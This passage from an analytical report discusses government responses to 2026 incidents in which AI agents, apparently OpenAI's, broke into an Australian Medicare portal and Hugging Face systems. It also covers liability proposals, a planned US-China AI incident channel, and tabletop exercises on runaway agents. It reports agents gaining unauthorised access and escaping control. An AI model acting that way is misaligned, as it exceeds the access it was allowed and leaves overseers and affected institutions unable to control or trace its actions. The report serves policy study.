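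Australian officials had more trouble with the criminal law. HeadTopics reports that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, under which prosecutors could ask whether a company had taken proper precautions. This would suit an incident like the Medicare breach better than an offence that requires intent to break in, since apparently nobody at OpenAI intended to do so. It would also place responsibility on the developer, who hardly appears in the Robot Insurgency scenario.

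Runaway agents became part of White House diplomacy with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a September summit that the two governments had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). President Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI development but said the authorities could intervene if necessary. President Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

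Australia concentrated on OpenAI, and the United States and China discussed runaway agents as a shared danger, so not all officials turned the incidents into a contest between states. The CSIS article about its Red Kraken exercise remains the clearest attempt to use the Hugging Face breach as a reason to compete with China.

### A channel to Beijing

On 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two countries would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House document didn't name the agencies that would run the channel or the kinds of incident that would trigger its use.

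In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US-funded broadcaster VOA, experts disagree about what should trigger the planned channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

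In 2026, Triolo's trigger might have required Washington to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face incident, while Chan's probably wouldn't have. Neither would clearly have covered the Medicare portal incident, because Australia isn't a party to the arrangement. A low threshold gives both governments practice with the channel before a serious emergency, but each may hesitate to reveal embarrassing details about its leading companies to a rival.

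Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. This dependence on domestic reporting is probably the channel's biggest weakness. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and OpenAI had taken as long to notify Washington as it took to notify Canberra, American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing for 83 days. In that time, Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion, traced it to an American company and suspected an American operation. A hotline couldn't have prevented the misunderstanding, because Washington wouldn't have known what OpenAI's agents had done.

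EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two sides were still setting up the direct channel for prompt warnings. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Those exchanges could do more to prevent a loss of control than the channel, which helps only after something has gone wrong.

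The plan closely resembles the back channel that Robot Insurgency participants had requested a year earlier, but that doesn't show that the exercises influenced it. After July, both governments had an obvious reason to want a back channel, and Bessent gave uncontrolled agents as an example of what they had discussed. Better evidence would be an official who traced the proposal to one of the sessions, or a government draft from before the attack that cited the exercises. The participants also wanted officials on both sides to be familiar with the danger and with one another before a crisis, which the September announcement didn't promise.

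### Exercises after the incidents

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published an exercise based on either incident. Members of Congress played Red Kraken on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, so the designers can't have built the game around that disclosure.

Designers now have much better material than they had in 2025. They could put OpenAI's real email among a day's ordinary vulnerability tips and time how long a team of public servants takes to notice that an AI agent broke in and to alert a minister. In another session, officials could play the staff who were on call on 27 June. They would have the same alert and the same incomplete understanding of what the agents were doing, and would decide whether to stop the test. The organisers could then show them what happened over the next three weeks.
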